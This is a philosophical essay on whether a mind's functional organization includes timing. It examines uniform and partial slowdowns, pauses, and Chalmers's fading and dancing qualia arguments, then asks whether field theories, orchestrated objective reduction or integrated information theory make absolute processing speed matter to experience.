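# Absolute Speed and Relative Timing in the Functional Organization of a Mind

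## Functional organization and where time enters it

Functionalism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind according to which a state is a pain or a belief because of its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever it is made of. On these views, a mind could in principle run on silicon chips or on a computer that simulates a brain cell by cell. Such a machine might take a thousand seconds to do what a brain does in one. Some of its parts might also run slower than others, for example because of a long wire or a busy processor.

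A *uniform slowdown* makes every process in a system take longer by the same factor. A *partial slowdown* slows some processes more than others, which changes the system's *relative timing*, meaning the order of its events and the ratios between the intervals that separate them. Whether a slowed system still has the same mind depends on what two systems must share to have the same organization, a question on which the philosopher David Chalmers gave an influential account.

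### Components, states and dependencies

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes functional organization as the abstract pattern of causal interaction among the components of a system, and perhaps between those components and the system's inputs and outputs. To specify one, he needs three things:

1. a number of abstract components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
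3. a system of dependency relations: how each component's state depends on the previous states of all components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on previous states.

The specification leaves open what the components are. A physical system realizes the organization if one can divide it into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, so that the causal dependencies among them match the specification.

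Any system has many functional organizations at once, because it can be divided coarsely or finely. At a very coarse grain, a brain is two hemispheres that influence each other, and many things that are not brains have a similar organization. Chalmers therefore asks for a grain "fine enough" to determine the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons probably suffices, and a coarser one might. He counts two systems as *functional isomorphs* if they share an organization at such a grain and are in corresponding states at the time in question. Without the second condition, a person's sleeping twin could count as their isomorph despite not sharing their experiences.

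Chalmers's *principle of organizational invariance* is the claim that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences qualitatively identical to the original's. He means this as a law of nature, so he allows that an unconscious isomorph is logically possible but denies that one could exist in a world with our laws.

Time enters the definition through one word, "previous". A component's state depends on what the components were doing before, which sets the order of the steps but not how long each one takes. The next state could follow after a millisecond or a century, and all three clauses would still hold.

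### The combinatorial-state automaton

Chalmers's formal version of the idea has the same feature. He developed it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), a reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that an ordinary rock implements every finite-state automaton. In its simplest form, such an automaton is a set of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam took a physical system between 12:00 and 12:07 and divided the period into seven one-minute intervals, though the construction would also work with unequal ones. He grouped the physical states from the odd-numbered intervals as A and those from the even-numbered ones as B. The system then runs through ABABABA, as an automaton that alternates between A and B would. If this is enough to implement a computation, and implementing the right computation is enough to have a mind, then rocks have minds.

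Chalmers answers that a real implementation has to support counterfactuals. The system *would* have to pass from A to B however it came to be in A, and the same must hold for every transition in the rule, including those that never occur. This requirement rules out the rock, but he shows that any system with a clock and a dial that stays where it is set still meets it for every automaton without inputs. He attributes this result to the automata, whose states are labels with no inner structure, and concludes that they are the wrong tool for describing a mind.

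In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, or CSA, the state is a vector (S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ). Each element can take a finite number of values, and each has its own function that gives its next value from the whole current vector and the current input:

S′ᵢ = fᵢ(S₁, …, Sₙ; I₁, …, Iₖ)

A physical system implements the CSA if each element corresponds to a distinct physical region and each formal transition corresponds to a reliable causal transition. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) gives the example of a CSA with 1,000 elements, each with ten possible values. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible vectors, and a physical system has to satisfy at least one conditional for each of them, which hardly any will do.

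Although the condition is strict, the function fᵢ does not include duration. Each physical state must reliably cause the next, but the condition does not specify how soon.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers uses two thought experiments about replacing neurons to argue that organization is enough for experience. He offers them as plausibility arguments and says they are not conclusive.

Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon system, Robot, has exactly the organization of a conscious person but no experience. We can construct a series of cases between the person and Robot by replacing one neuron with a chip that performs the same local function, then a neighboring neuron, and so on until no neurons remain. Every system in the series has the same organization, so every one behaves and talks as the person did. But by hypothesis, the person's experience is gone by the end of the series.

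Experience might vanish at a single step. Changing one neuron, or a few molecules if the steps are finer, would then switch a whole field of experience on or off. Chalmers rejects this because it would put a brute discontinuity into the laws of nature, unlike any we find elsewhere. Experience might instead fade gradually. Joe, who is halfway through the process, would then exclaim over the bright red and yellow uniforms at a basketball game while experiencing tepid pink and murky brown. He would complain about the noise while hearing a distant rumble. He would reason as well as anyone, yet be wrong about nearly everything in his own experience and have no way to find out. Chalmers judges this much less plausible than the alternative, that nothing fades and Robot is conscious.

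Chalmers denies that the argument is a sorites, the old puzzle in which removing single grains never turns a heap into a non-heap, though it resembles one. He accepts a continuum of cases and objects to what the middle cases would be like. A better objection is that people can be this wrong about their own experience. Some patients with cortical blindness insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their capacity to form beliefs is damaged and Joe's is not. Ned Block, another philosopher of mind, thinks this begs the question. He argues that Joe's complete failure of introspection sounds like a pathology, and that Joe counts as healthy only if we already assume that health is a matter of functional organization. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, finds Block's complaint understandable but would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

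In his own reply, Mogensen supposes that an experience is identical to a certain brain-wide pattern of neural activity, as water is identical to H₂O. In this pattern, synchronized activity binds distant populations of neurons into one coherent representation. Replacing neurons with chips does not substitute a weaker pattern for this one, but it makes it unclear whether the half-silicon assembly is still a brain, and so whether its activity still counts as *brain* activity. "Brain" has vague boundaries, so no particular chip marks the change. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other, so he does not have an experience of tepid pink that he is mistaken about.

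Mogensen's position is hardest to defend if the surgeon replaces all the visual neurons first. One would expect Joe to go blind, keep his hearing, and insist that he sees everything, so he would again be deluded about his own experience. To avoid this result, Mogensen needs *neural holism*, the claim that the regions that encode sound realize experience only as parts of the overarching pattern, so auditory experience cannot continue by itself once visual experience is gone. He derives this from the view that the conscious whole is prior to its parts, which Chalmers also accepts with some caveats. Victor Lamme's theory that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience conflicts with neural holism. But if Lamme is right, people may well have experiences that introspection cannot reach, which weakens Chalmers's argument too.

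Mogensen says he is confident about the vagueness but goes back and forth on the holism. He has therefore made the principle easier to deny, without showing that it is false. Because the pattern he describes is *synchronized*, someone who rejects the principle for his reasons may still have to care about the relative timing of neural events.

### Dancing qualia

Chalmers's other thought experiment considers the possibility that Robot, even if conscious, might see blue where the person sees red. If the two ends of the same series differ as much as red and blue, then in steps of one tenth of the brain, some pair of neighbors must differ noticeably. These neighbors are alike except that one has a silicon circuit where the other has neurons. Suppose that silicon circuit is installed as a backup in the head of the neighbor who has neurons there, with a switch between the two circuits. Flipping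 the switch makes the apple on the desk look blue instead of red, and flipping it again makes it look red. But the organization never changes, so the person has no disposition to say that something odd happened and keeps talking about a red apple. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that a rational person who is paying full attention could miss the change.

In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) think the argument equivocates between a change of experience and an experience of change. They call the whole system with the neural circuit CarboBob and the whole system with the silicon circuit SiliBob. After the flip, SiliBob's experience differs from the one CarboBob was having, but it does not follow that SiliBob, or anyone, experiences a difference. Chalmers makes that inference without an argument. The objection seems fair, since so much of the thought experiment's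 force comes from imagining a single subject who sees the colors dance. Chalmers originally thought dancing qualia the more powerful case, but according to Mogensen he now ranks fading qualia above it.

Both thought experiments rely on chips that keep time with the neurons around them. Chalmers asks for a chip with the right input/output function and does not say whether the delay between input and output is part of that function. It had better be. A chip that computed the right signal and delivered it late could upset its neighbors, and then the series would no longer consist of isomorphs. (He does concede that one cannot simply swap circuits between systems that run at very different speeds.)

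### Three units and a window

A late signal can keep a unit from firing. For example, units A and B each send a signal to unit C at the same moment. A's signal takes 10 milliseconds to arrive and B's takes 11. C fires only if the two signals arrive within 2 milliseconds of each other. Some real neurons are selective in roughly this way.

| Change | A arrives after | B arrives after | Gap | C's window | C fires? |
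|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 ms | 11 ms | 1 ms | 2 ms | Yes |
| Everything a thousand times slower, window included | 10 s | 11 s | 1 s | 2 s | Yes |
| Only B's path slower, by half | 10 ms | 16.5 ms | 6.5 ms | 2 ms | No |
| Both paths a thousand times slower, window unchanged | 10 s | 11 s | 1 s | 2 ms | No |

C fires when |a − b| ≤ w, where a and b are the two delays and w is the window. Multiplying all three by k gives k|a − b| ≤ kw, which is the same condition. Multiplying only some of them can change whether C fires. In the last row, both delays grow by the same factor, but C does not fire because the window is also a process and its duration did not change.

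A partial slowdown does not always matter. If B's delay grew from 11 to 12 milliseconds, C would still fire. C would also fire if both paths took twice as long and the window stayed the same, because the gap would be exactly 2 milliseconds, just inside the window. With the 16.5-millisecond path, C can still fire, but only when B sends its signal between 4.5 and 8.5 milliseconds before A. In the original arrangement, C fired when B sent its signal anywhere from 3 milliseconds before A to 1 millisecond after. These ranges do not overlap, so C now detects something different.

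### Is the timing already in there?

Chalmers's definition can handle this example without mentioning milliseconds if we describe the system coarsely, as three components that either fire or stay silent, with the rule that C fires if A and B have just fired together. If B's path takes 16.5 milliseconds, the rule is false, so the dependency relations have changed and with them the organization. The rule still holds at 12 milliseconds, so the systems are the same at this grain.

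A finer description can also make that small delay part of the functional organization. If each path is a row of cells that pass the signal along, one cell per half-millisecond step, A's path has 20 cells, B's has 22, and C needs a memory that reaches back four steps. A 12-millisecond path would have 24 cells and a 16.5-millisecond path 33. Because the number of components is part of the definition of a functional organization, systems whose paths have different numbers of cells have different organizations. The thousandfold uniform slowdown changes none of these counts and only lengthens each step to half a second.

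This works because all the elements of a CSA update together, so durations can be compared by counting steps. As far as anyone knows, a brain has no common step. Whoever writes the description chooses the half-millisecond step, and a different choice would treat some systems as the same that this one distinguishes.

Chalmers's examples give some support both to including timing in a system's functional organization and to leaving it out. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* he calls a system's abstract causal organization its *causal topology*, and he lists changes that preserve it, such as moving the system, stretching or distorting it, replacing small parts with parts that do the same local job, or replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one. Changes of speed are not on the list, but stretching can change a delay. If B's path is stretched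 to one and a half times its length and the signal travels as fast as before, the delay is 16.5 milliseconds. Chalmers would presumably say that this stretch does not preserve causal topology, since it alters the pattern of interaction among the parts. In that case delays belong to causal topology, at least where they are large enough to change what some part does.

Chalmers also notes that the CSA is discrete in time, and that anyone who thinks cognition is continuous can replace the steps with differential equations. Rates then appear explicitly. If dx/dt = f(x) describes the original system, dx/dt = f(x)/k describes the same system uniformly slowed by a factor of k. The slowed system passes through the same states in the same order, but its equation is different, which leaves open whether k makes a difference to the organization. Chalmers does not address this question. He introduces the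 equations to answer a worry about analog quantities, and he thinks a discrete description can capture everything important.

*The Place of Time in Cognition* reports that advocates of dynamical systems theory in cognitive science object to symbolic models because cognition unfolds in real time and the models leave this out, so they need additional, explicit timing assumptions. Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, agrees that standard formalisms omit timing, since a Turing machine's description does not specify how much real time a step takes. He does not count this against computational theories of mind, because he thinks the critics confuse the formal model with its physical implementation, and timing belongs to the implementation. He therefore argues that Chalmers's theory of implementation should include timing. Psychologists measure reaction times to find out which of several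 processes a brain is running, as in the classic experiments on how people mentally rotate images, and processes that compute the same function can take different amounts of time.

That argument concerns what explains behavior and does not settle what experience depends on. The principle of organizational invariance depends heavily on the phrase "behavioral dispositions", because these dispositions determine how finely functional organization must be described. After a thousandfold uniform slowdown, a person who answers a question in half a second would take more than eight minutes to give the same answer. If the pace of an answer is part of the disposition, the slowed person is not a functional isomorph of the original, and the principle does not apply. If only the words count, the two may well be isomorphs, in which case the principle implies that they have the same experiences. Chalmers's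 definition does not decide between these readings. It leaves open whether the steps and dependencies of a functional organization already include the timing that matters to a mind, or whether timing must be added.

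## Slowing every process by the same factor

Suppose that only the pace of a system changes. Let x be a list of numbers that gives the system's complete state, including every voltage, every chemical concentration and every signal on its way along a fiber. If the system is closed, so that nothing outside affects it, its present state fixes how it will change:

dx/dt = F(x)

Now take a second system that at time t is where the first was at time t/k:

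y(t) = x(t/k)

By the chain rule, its equation is

dy/dt = F(y)/k

The second system's rates are all k times smaller than the first's, so it passes through the same states in the same order but takes k times as long.

Nothing in the slowed system can detect the difference. A clock reading, a memory or a judgment such as "that took a while" is a feature of the system's state, g(x). Since y(kt) = x(t), we have g(y(kt)) = g(x(t)) for any g. If a pendulum in the original system swings forty times while a kettle boils, it also swings forty times in the slowed system, and anyone there who counts the swings will get forty.

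This only works if x describes the complete state of the system. If x left out signals in transit, dividing F by k would slow the parts but not the signals travelling between them. Any random noise must also be slowed. In the standard model of continuous random jitter, this means dividing the noise's strength by √k rather than k. The slowed system is then as likely as the original to go through any given sequence of states, though on a particular run the two may go through different ones.

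### Varying rates and inputs

The rate can also vary, provided that it is the same for every component at each moment. Call it r(t), so that dy/dt = r(t)F(y), and let

τ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds

Here τ(t) is the amount of the original system's time that the slowed system has covered by time t, and the solution is y(t) = x(τ(t)). A constant rate of 1/k gives the uniform slowdown. If the rate r is zero for a while, τ stops growing and every component stays fixed, which is a global pause. Ten seconds at full rate, a year at zero and another ten seconds at full rate leave the system in the same state as twenty uninterrupted seconds at full rate, so the state contains no trace of the year.

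A uniform slowdown preserves the ratios between durations measured by an outside clock, but a slowdown that varies over time does not. If the system's rate halves between two equally long notes, the second lasts twice as long as the first by the outside clock. A clock inside the system also runs at half speed during the second note, so the notes are still equal by the inside clock. Events also happen in the same order, and the same process finishes first when two compete.

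Most systems receive input from outside. With an input u(t), the original equation becomes dx/dt = F(x, u(t)), and the slowed one becomes dy/dt = F(y, u(t/k))/k, so the input must also arrive k times as slowly. For a listener slowed a thousandfold, a 200-hertz voice must reach the ear at one vibration every five seconds. A simulation can do this by slowing the simulated world along with the mind.

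*Causal Event Networks* (2014) claims that consciousness stays the same when a brain runs faster, provided its inputs do too. It also claims that consciousness needs a minimum density of computation in space and time. If that density is measured in operations per second by an outside clock, a large enough slowdown would take a mind below the minimum, although no speed-up would.

### Undetectable and unchanged

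In *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, the physicist Igor Salom (2020) relies on the closed-system result to argue that a computer simulating minds can be arbitrarily slow, because agents in a closed simulation perceive time only relative to other events in it. He then replaces the computer with a wooden machine that reads and writes X's and O's in sand. In the simulation, an android slams his finger in a door. Someone using part of the sand as a screen might wait a thousand years for each frame, but the android would still be in pain. Salom wants this to sound strange because he is arguing against the view that classical physics is enough to explain consciousness.

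The agents' inability to detect the slowdown does not by itself show that their experience is unchanged. To draw that conclusion, Salom relies on an earlier premise that two agents who behave alike have the same *level* of experience. He explicitly allows that their qualia may differ in detail, so even if his argument succeeds, the slowed android might see blue where the fast one saw red. The wooden machine also differs from a brain in more than speed, since it does one thing at a time and a brain does many at once.

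Computability theory has a similar result. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) claims to prove that a simulated machine cannot compute how much time the machine running it uses. Again, this limits what the simulated machine can find out, and an effect on experience might be among the things it cannot.

Under relativity, a traveler moving at 99.99995 percent of the speed of light does everything about a thousand times more slowly as measured from Earth, and nobody expects the traveler's experience to be different. A clock beside the traveler slows by the same factor, so the traveler's neurons take their usual number of milliseconds by that clock. This is therefore not a case of a brain that runs slowly by the clock next to it.

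### Chalmers's exception for speed

Chalmers deals with speed in a few sentences near the end of his dancing qualia argument, in which a switch swaps a neural circuit for a silicon one. If the silicon isomorph is much faster or slower than the person, its circuit will not work in the person's head. He therefore proposes running the experiment on a slowed-down or sped-up version of the system. For example, if the isomorph is a thousand times slower, we slow the person by the same factor and then install the circuit.

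If the argument works, it shows that the slowed person has the same experience as the slow isomorph, and that the person at normal speed has the same experience as an isomorph at normal speed. It does not show that slowing a person leaves their experience unchanged, because both circuits have to run at the same speed every time the switch flips. Chalmers concedes that he has left open "the possibility that a change in speed might invert qualia", but replies that it would be "quite arbitrary" if speed could do this when nothing else could.

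The concession should be wider. Chalmers also uses the dancing qualia argument against the idea that an isomorph might have no experience at all, and the same exception applies there. The switch does not rule out the possibility that a slow enough mind might be unconscious.

A law on which experience changes below a certain speed must contain a constant with units of time, such as a number of milliseconds. Functional organization does not supply one, so there is a decent argument for calling such a law arbitrary. Someone who simply says that qualia invert at one three-hundredth of normal speed has made the number up. But physics has many constants that have units of time or can be combined to give a time, and Chalmers himself thinks that a law of nature links organization to experience. A theory that ties experience to a physical process with a fixed timescale would have a reason for its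 number, so it would not be arbitrary in this way.

Chalmers may also rely more than he acknowledges on speed not mattering. He extends the fading qualia argument to a brain whose neurons we replace with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's tasks until one person does all the work and keeps the state of each neuron on paper. He concludes that this system would have experiences. With his figure of 10¹¹ neurons, updating each one once would take about 3,200 years at one record per second. Either the person works impossibly fast, or the series of cases includes an enormous slowdown that Chalmers does not mention.

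### The missing premise

To connect a mind at one speed with the same mind at another, one needs something like this:

*A uniformly slowed subject, with inputs slowed to match, makes the same judgments in the same order as the original.*

The argument also needs the assumption that the dancing qualia argument relies on, that a rational subject who is paying attention can notice a significant change in experience. Since the slowed subject makes the same judgments as the original, this assumption implies that slowing someone down does not significantly change what the experience is like. If it did, the slowed subject would judge that something had changed, and the original made no such judgment.

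The best defense of the premise is the derivation itself, together with Chalmers's reply to the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined that a person whose neurons were being replaced might think "I'm going totally blind" while their voice went on describing red objects. Chalmers answers that the system has no room for the new belief, since a belief has to show up somewhere in how the system functions. A uniform slowdown leaves even less room, because it preserves every state in x, whereas neural replacement preserves functional states but changes the material that realizes them. A belief that everything has become slow would need a state that the original never had.

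The slowed subject's judgments about duration might not mean the same as the original's. When the original thinks "that lasted a second", the thought is about a second. The slowed subject has the same thought about an event that lasted a thousand seconds, so the thought is either false or about a different length of time. Which of these is true depends on whether a thought's content is partly determined by what it is connected to outside the head. Judgments like "the apple is still red" don't raise this problem.

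A stronger objection targets the step from judgments to experience. The two systems pass through the same states, but dy/dt is k times smaller than dx/dt was in the same state. Experience could still reflect this difference, even though no judgment can. In *Against functionalism*, a dialogue between a functionalist and a skeptic, the functionalist says that real running time is not part of a computation as such, unlike its time complexity or description length. The skeptic replies that whatever physical processes are behind consciousness may depend on properties that are not part of the computation.

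Two objections to dancing qualia also help the skeptic. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't think it at all absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in experience. A commenter sides with Chalmers because he never claimed the scenario was contradictory, only that it was something like very weird. Van Heuveln and colleagues would point out that a slowed subject may have a different experience without having an experience *of* the difference. The premise can therefore be true and the conclusion false, but the subject's mind would then be permanently wrong about itself.

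### Lowering the rate gradually

How serious that drawback is depends on what happens between the two speeds. Chalmers notes that a subject's history, his other exception, can vary across a series of fading qualia cases even though flipping a switch cannot change it. The same is true of speed, though he does not say so.

Suppose the fan and the basketball game are slowed together, their common rate halved ten times to 1/1,024 of normal, and that the fan has no experience at the lowest rate. If experience vanishes suddenly, the fan sees bright red uniforms at one rate and experiences nothing at a very slightly lower one. If it fades, then at some intermediate rate the fan exclaims over bright red while experiencing tepid pink. Both outcomes are as implausible as they were when a surgeon was replacing neurons with silicon. In one way they are worse, because the fan still has a complete, living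 brain, so silicon can't explain the change.

Still, Mogensen's reply to neural replacement, which appeals to vagueness, is easier to make against the gradual slowdown. An opponent who identifies an experience with a pattern of brain activity could say that the pattern has a characteristic pace with vague limits. Halfway through the slowdown, it would be indeterminate whether the fan has the bright experience, and the fan would have no tepid experience to be wrong about. Mogensen also needed neural holism to deal with a surgeon who replaces the visual neurons first. The opponent does not need it here, because a uniform slowdown affects sight and hearing equally.

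The argument from gradual fading does not work against inversion because, as Chalmers points out, someone whose red has drifted toward blue still experiences all the distinctions they claim to experience, so they are not deluded in the way the fading fan is. One can instead use a dial that sets the fan's processing speed. If slowing the fan through ten steps turns red into blue, at least two neighboring rates must give noticeably different colors. If someone turns the dial back and forth between those rates while the fan looks at a uniform, the color the fan experiences switches back and forth, but the fan keeps calling it red. This avoids the problem of mismatched circuits, since the dial swaps no parts.

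The dial has a weakness that the switch did not. When Chalmers flips the switch, at least nine tenths of the brain stays as it was, and he warns that changing as much as half might create a new person, who could not be expected to notice anything. The dial replaces no part of the brain, but it changes the speed of every process, including whatever the fan would use to compare the colors. I think the dial should still persuade most people whom the switch persuades, though the rest have slightly more room to doubt it.

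### Pausing a mind

The extreme case of slowing a computation is stopping it. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, repeat two questions that Shiller had raised. If someone halts a computation while its subject is in the middle of an experience and restarts it a thousand years later, did that experience last a thousand years, or did the subject have none in between? And would a computer that takes a millennium over each clock cycle have periodic experiences? Campero and colleagues class these as problems for computational functionalism as strictly stated. This is the view that computational organization determines consciousness, and it defines computations by their steps, not by how long the steps take. They think its central idea would survive a richer notion of computation that included time.

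The subject cannot settle either question, because its state is the same after the pause as before it. Suppose one system runs at a constant thousandth of normal speed, and another runs at full speed for one millisecond and then stops for 999. Each gets through one millisecond of the original process every second, and neither is ever a full millisecond of that process ahead. An ordinary processor with a lowered clock rate is more like the second system, because signals cross the chip as fast as before and then wait. If there is no experience during a pause but slowed experience is continuous, the first system is conscious all the time and the second only a thousandth of the time, even though they go through the same states at almost the same times. One can accept this, but then whether a slowed mind's experience has gaps depends on how the engineer slowed it.

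Pruss (2020), in *Timeless flow of consciousness*, considers the opposite limit, in which computation takes no time. In a Newtonian world with perfectly rigid gears, one turn of a crank could move every gear at once, performing all the computations of a lifetime simultaneously. He concludes that either computational theories of mind are false or the subjective flow of consciousness takes no real time. A commenter suggests, plausibly, that if a day of experience begins with red and ends with green, any exactly similar stream of experience must have its green sensation after its red one. The gears would violate this principle.

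Every slowdown, speed-up and pause described above satisfies this principle, since none of them makes two successive states simultaneous. The gears also differ in organization, by Chalmers's definition, from even a very fast brain, because a brain reuses the same neurons while this machine has a separate gear for each intermediate result. A functionalist can therefore accept any finite speed and still deny that the gears have a mind.

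## Theories on which the absolute rate matters

Some things, such as visible light, depend on their absolute rate. Visible light is an electromagnetic wave that oscillates between roughly 400 and 790 trillion times a second. A wave that oscillates a thousand times more slowly than green light has the same shape and the same order of crests, but its wavelength is about half a millimeter and nobody can see it. A photon's energy is proportional to its frequency. The eye's pigments do not respond to photons with too little energy, and its lens absorbs most of those with too much. Chalmers's charge of arbitrariness does not apply to these limits, because the eye sets them and does not slow down with the light.

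A mind's rate could matter in the same way if experience depended on a physical process with its own fixed pace.

### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland used an analogy with light to answer Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese but follows written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside the room believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker. Since nothing in the room understands Chinese, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) object to his premise that syntax, the rule-governed handling of symbols, can never by itself amount to meaning. They think this premise assumes nearly everything he wants to prove.

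To show this, they construct a parallel argument against James Clerk Maxwell's 1864 proposal that light is an electromagnetic wave. An imagined critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces alone can never amount to luminance, so light cannot be electromagnetic. In support, the critic describes a man pumping a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

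Maxwell could reply that the magnet moves too slowly by a factor of 10¹⁵. The critic would answer that frequency is irrelevant, just as Searle insists that a slow thinker should still be a thinker. Maxwell could also reply that the room is full of light too feeble to see. The Churchlands think this second reply is correct, but that people in the 1860s would have laughed at it. They conclude that Searle's room is no better as evidence about understanding than a dark room is as evidence about the nature of light, which is no evidence at all.

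The Churchlands do not themselves think that slowness prevents thought. They agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, and they doubt that a rule-following symbol machine has the right architecture for a mind. Searle describes a gym full of people connected like neurons. The Churchlands answer that a fair version would need at least 10¹⁴ people, and that if someone assembled it faithfully, we should assume by default that this "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain" would think.

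Their example supports different conclusions about slow minds depending on what "light" means. The man with the magnet makes electromagnetic radiation, with a wavelength of 300,000 kilometers if he pumps once a second, but he makes no visible light. The analogy doesn't show which of these a mind resembles. Someone who thinks minds resemble visible light has to identify the process with a fixed pace, and three families of theory offer candidates.

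### Electromagnetic fields

Around 2000, the geneticist Johnjoe McFadden and the neurophysiologist Susan Pockett separately proposed that consciousness resides in the brain's electromagnetic field, which neural activity produces. Campero and colleagues describe two attractions of such theories. A field is a single thing, so it might explain how color, shape and place come together in one experience. It also spreads almost instantly, while signals cross synapses slowly.

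To see what a slowdown does to a field, suppose the same charges move along the same paths but take k times as long.

- The electric field of the charges themselves depends on where they are, so at each stage it is the same as before.
- A current is charge per second, so every current is k times weaker, and so is the magnetic field it produces.
- A changing magnetic field induces a further electric field, in proportion to how fast it changes. Since the magnetic field is k times weaker and changes k times more slowly, the induced field is k² times weaker.

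If a brain ran a thousand times slower, its magnetic field would be a thousandth as strong and its induced electric field a millionth as strong. If experience depended on the strength of the induced field, the slowed brain would have almost no experience. But induced fields are an unlikely basis for consciousness, because even at normal speed they are so weak that neuroscientists usually leave them out of their calculations.

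Scalp electrodes detect a field that comes mostly from currents flowing through the fluid and tissue between cells. If these currents are a thousand times weaker and the tissue conducts as well as before, the field is a thousand times weaker too. A strictly uniform slowdown would also reduce the tissue's conductivity by a factor of a thousand, so the voltages would be the same as in the original brain.

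This difference matters for McFadden's theory because he thinks the field also acts on neurons, causing some that are close to firing to fire. With a field a thousandth as strong, some of those neurons would not fire. The slowdown would then change the functional organization, so this case does not show that rate matters by itself. If the voltages are instead preserved, the same spatial patterns follow one another in the same order, and a rhythm of 40 cycles a second becomes one cycle every 25 seconds. A field theorist could still hold that experience requires the faster rhythm. Campero and colleagues mention the neuroscientist Earl Miller's proposal that different frequency bands carry different information, but this does not support that requirement, since a uniform slowdown preserves the ratios between the bands.

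The speed at which fields spread limits how fast a mind could run. At its speed in empty space, a field would cross a 15-centimeter brain in about half a nanosecond, which is far shorter than a neural event that lasts a millisecond. If the brain ran two million times faster, the event would also last half a nanosecond, and the field would no longer link the whole brain within that time. If the brain ran slower, the field would cross it in an even smaller fraction of the event.

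### Orchestrated objective reduction

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff tie consciousness to a process whose duration depends on constants of nature. In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition of two positions. Penrose proposes that gravity makes the superposition collapse into one of them, even if nobody measures it, after a time of about

τ ≈ ħ/E_G

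Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A superposition that involves more mass has a larger E_G and collapses sooner. According to *orchestrated objective reduction*, such superpositions form in microtubules, the protein tubes inside neurons, and their collapses produce moments of experience.

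If a collapse occurs every 25 milliseconds, E_G must be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. If neural signaling slowed a thousandfold while the superpositions in the microtubules stayed the same size, collapses would still occur forty times a second, so a neural cycle that used to contain one collapse would contain a thousand. The theory gives no reason to expect the same experience after this partial slowdown.

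Slowing the collapses too would require making E_G a thousand times smaller. Penrose and Hameroff calculate E_G as proportional to the number of proteins in the superposition, so it would need about a thousandth as many. That would be a different physical state, but a uniform slowdown is supposed to preserve every state and change only the rates. Because the state determines the rate of collapse, no brain could go through the same collapses a thousand times more slowly unless ħ or the strength of gravity changed. On versions of the theory that link a larger E_G to more intense experience, each moment in the slowed brain would also be less intense.

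The slower collapses would also strengthen the best-known objection to the theory. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the brain's warmth would destroy superpositions in microtubules within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Supporters dispute his figure, but the theory already requires superpositions to last for milliseconds, and in the slowed brain they would have to last for 25 seconds.

### Integrated information theory

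Integrated information theory (IIT), first proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, seems to assign consciousness a definite timescale. A system's integrated information, φₛ, measures how much the system as a whole, in its current state, constrains its own past and future beyond what its parts do separately. Among overlapping candidate systems, the conscious one is the one with the highest φₛ. The candidates include coarser and finer descriptions of the same matter, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* allows the time grain of neurons to be minutes, seconds, milliseconds or microseconds, whichever gives the highest φₛ.

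Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, suggest that the brain's temporal grain may be about 30 milliseconds if the relevant units are minicolumns (small vertical groups of neurons). They add that only one timescale matters from the subject's own perspective. On their account, changing when neurons fire has no effect on experience if it leaves every unit in the same state at that grain.

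The definitions behind this estimate are stated in updates rather than seconds. Marshall and colleagues start from *micro units*, the finest units that anyone can manipulate and observe, and a table of the probabilities of moving from each overall state to the next. Each step in the table is one micro update. A larger unit J has an update grain, τ_J, of a whole number of micro updates. Marshall and colleagues also avoid the phrase "over time" because they do not want to assume that space and time are fundamental.

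One of their examples has eight noisy units in two groups of four. The highest φₛ for any system of individual units is 0.135. Treating each group as one unit, whose state depends on two successive micro updates, raises φₛ to 1.118. These values would be the same whether an update took a microsecond or a year.

Marshall and colleagues do not discuss slowed systems, but their definitions imply an answer when everything slows, including the micro updates. The table of probabilities is then unchanged, so every candidate has the same φₛ as before and the same one wins. A grain of 30 milliseconds becomes 30 seconds after a thousandfold slowdown. The grain stretches with the system, and the theory gives no reason to expect the experience to change. (Its account of felt time, in Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024), in *Why does time feel the way it does?*, likewise does not rely on a process that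 unfolds in clock time.)

An engineer who slows a brain or a chip does not slow the physics of its atoms, however. If the micro updates belong to that physics, a neural step now takes a thousand times as many of them, and noise becomes important. Take a unit that is meant to hold its state but flips by accident in 1 percent of updates. After n updates, the chance that it is in its original state is

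½(1 + 0.98ⁿ)

If noise flips a unit in 1 percent of updates, the chance that the unit is in its starting state is 99 percent after one update and almost exactly 50 percent after a thousand, when its state carries practically no information about where it started. A grain a thousand times longer would therefore be useless for this unit. If the noise slows too, so that the unit flips in 0.001 percent of updates, the chance after a thousand updates is again about 99 percent, and the longer grain works as well as the old one did.

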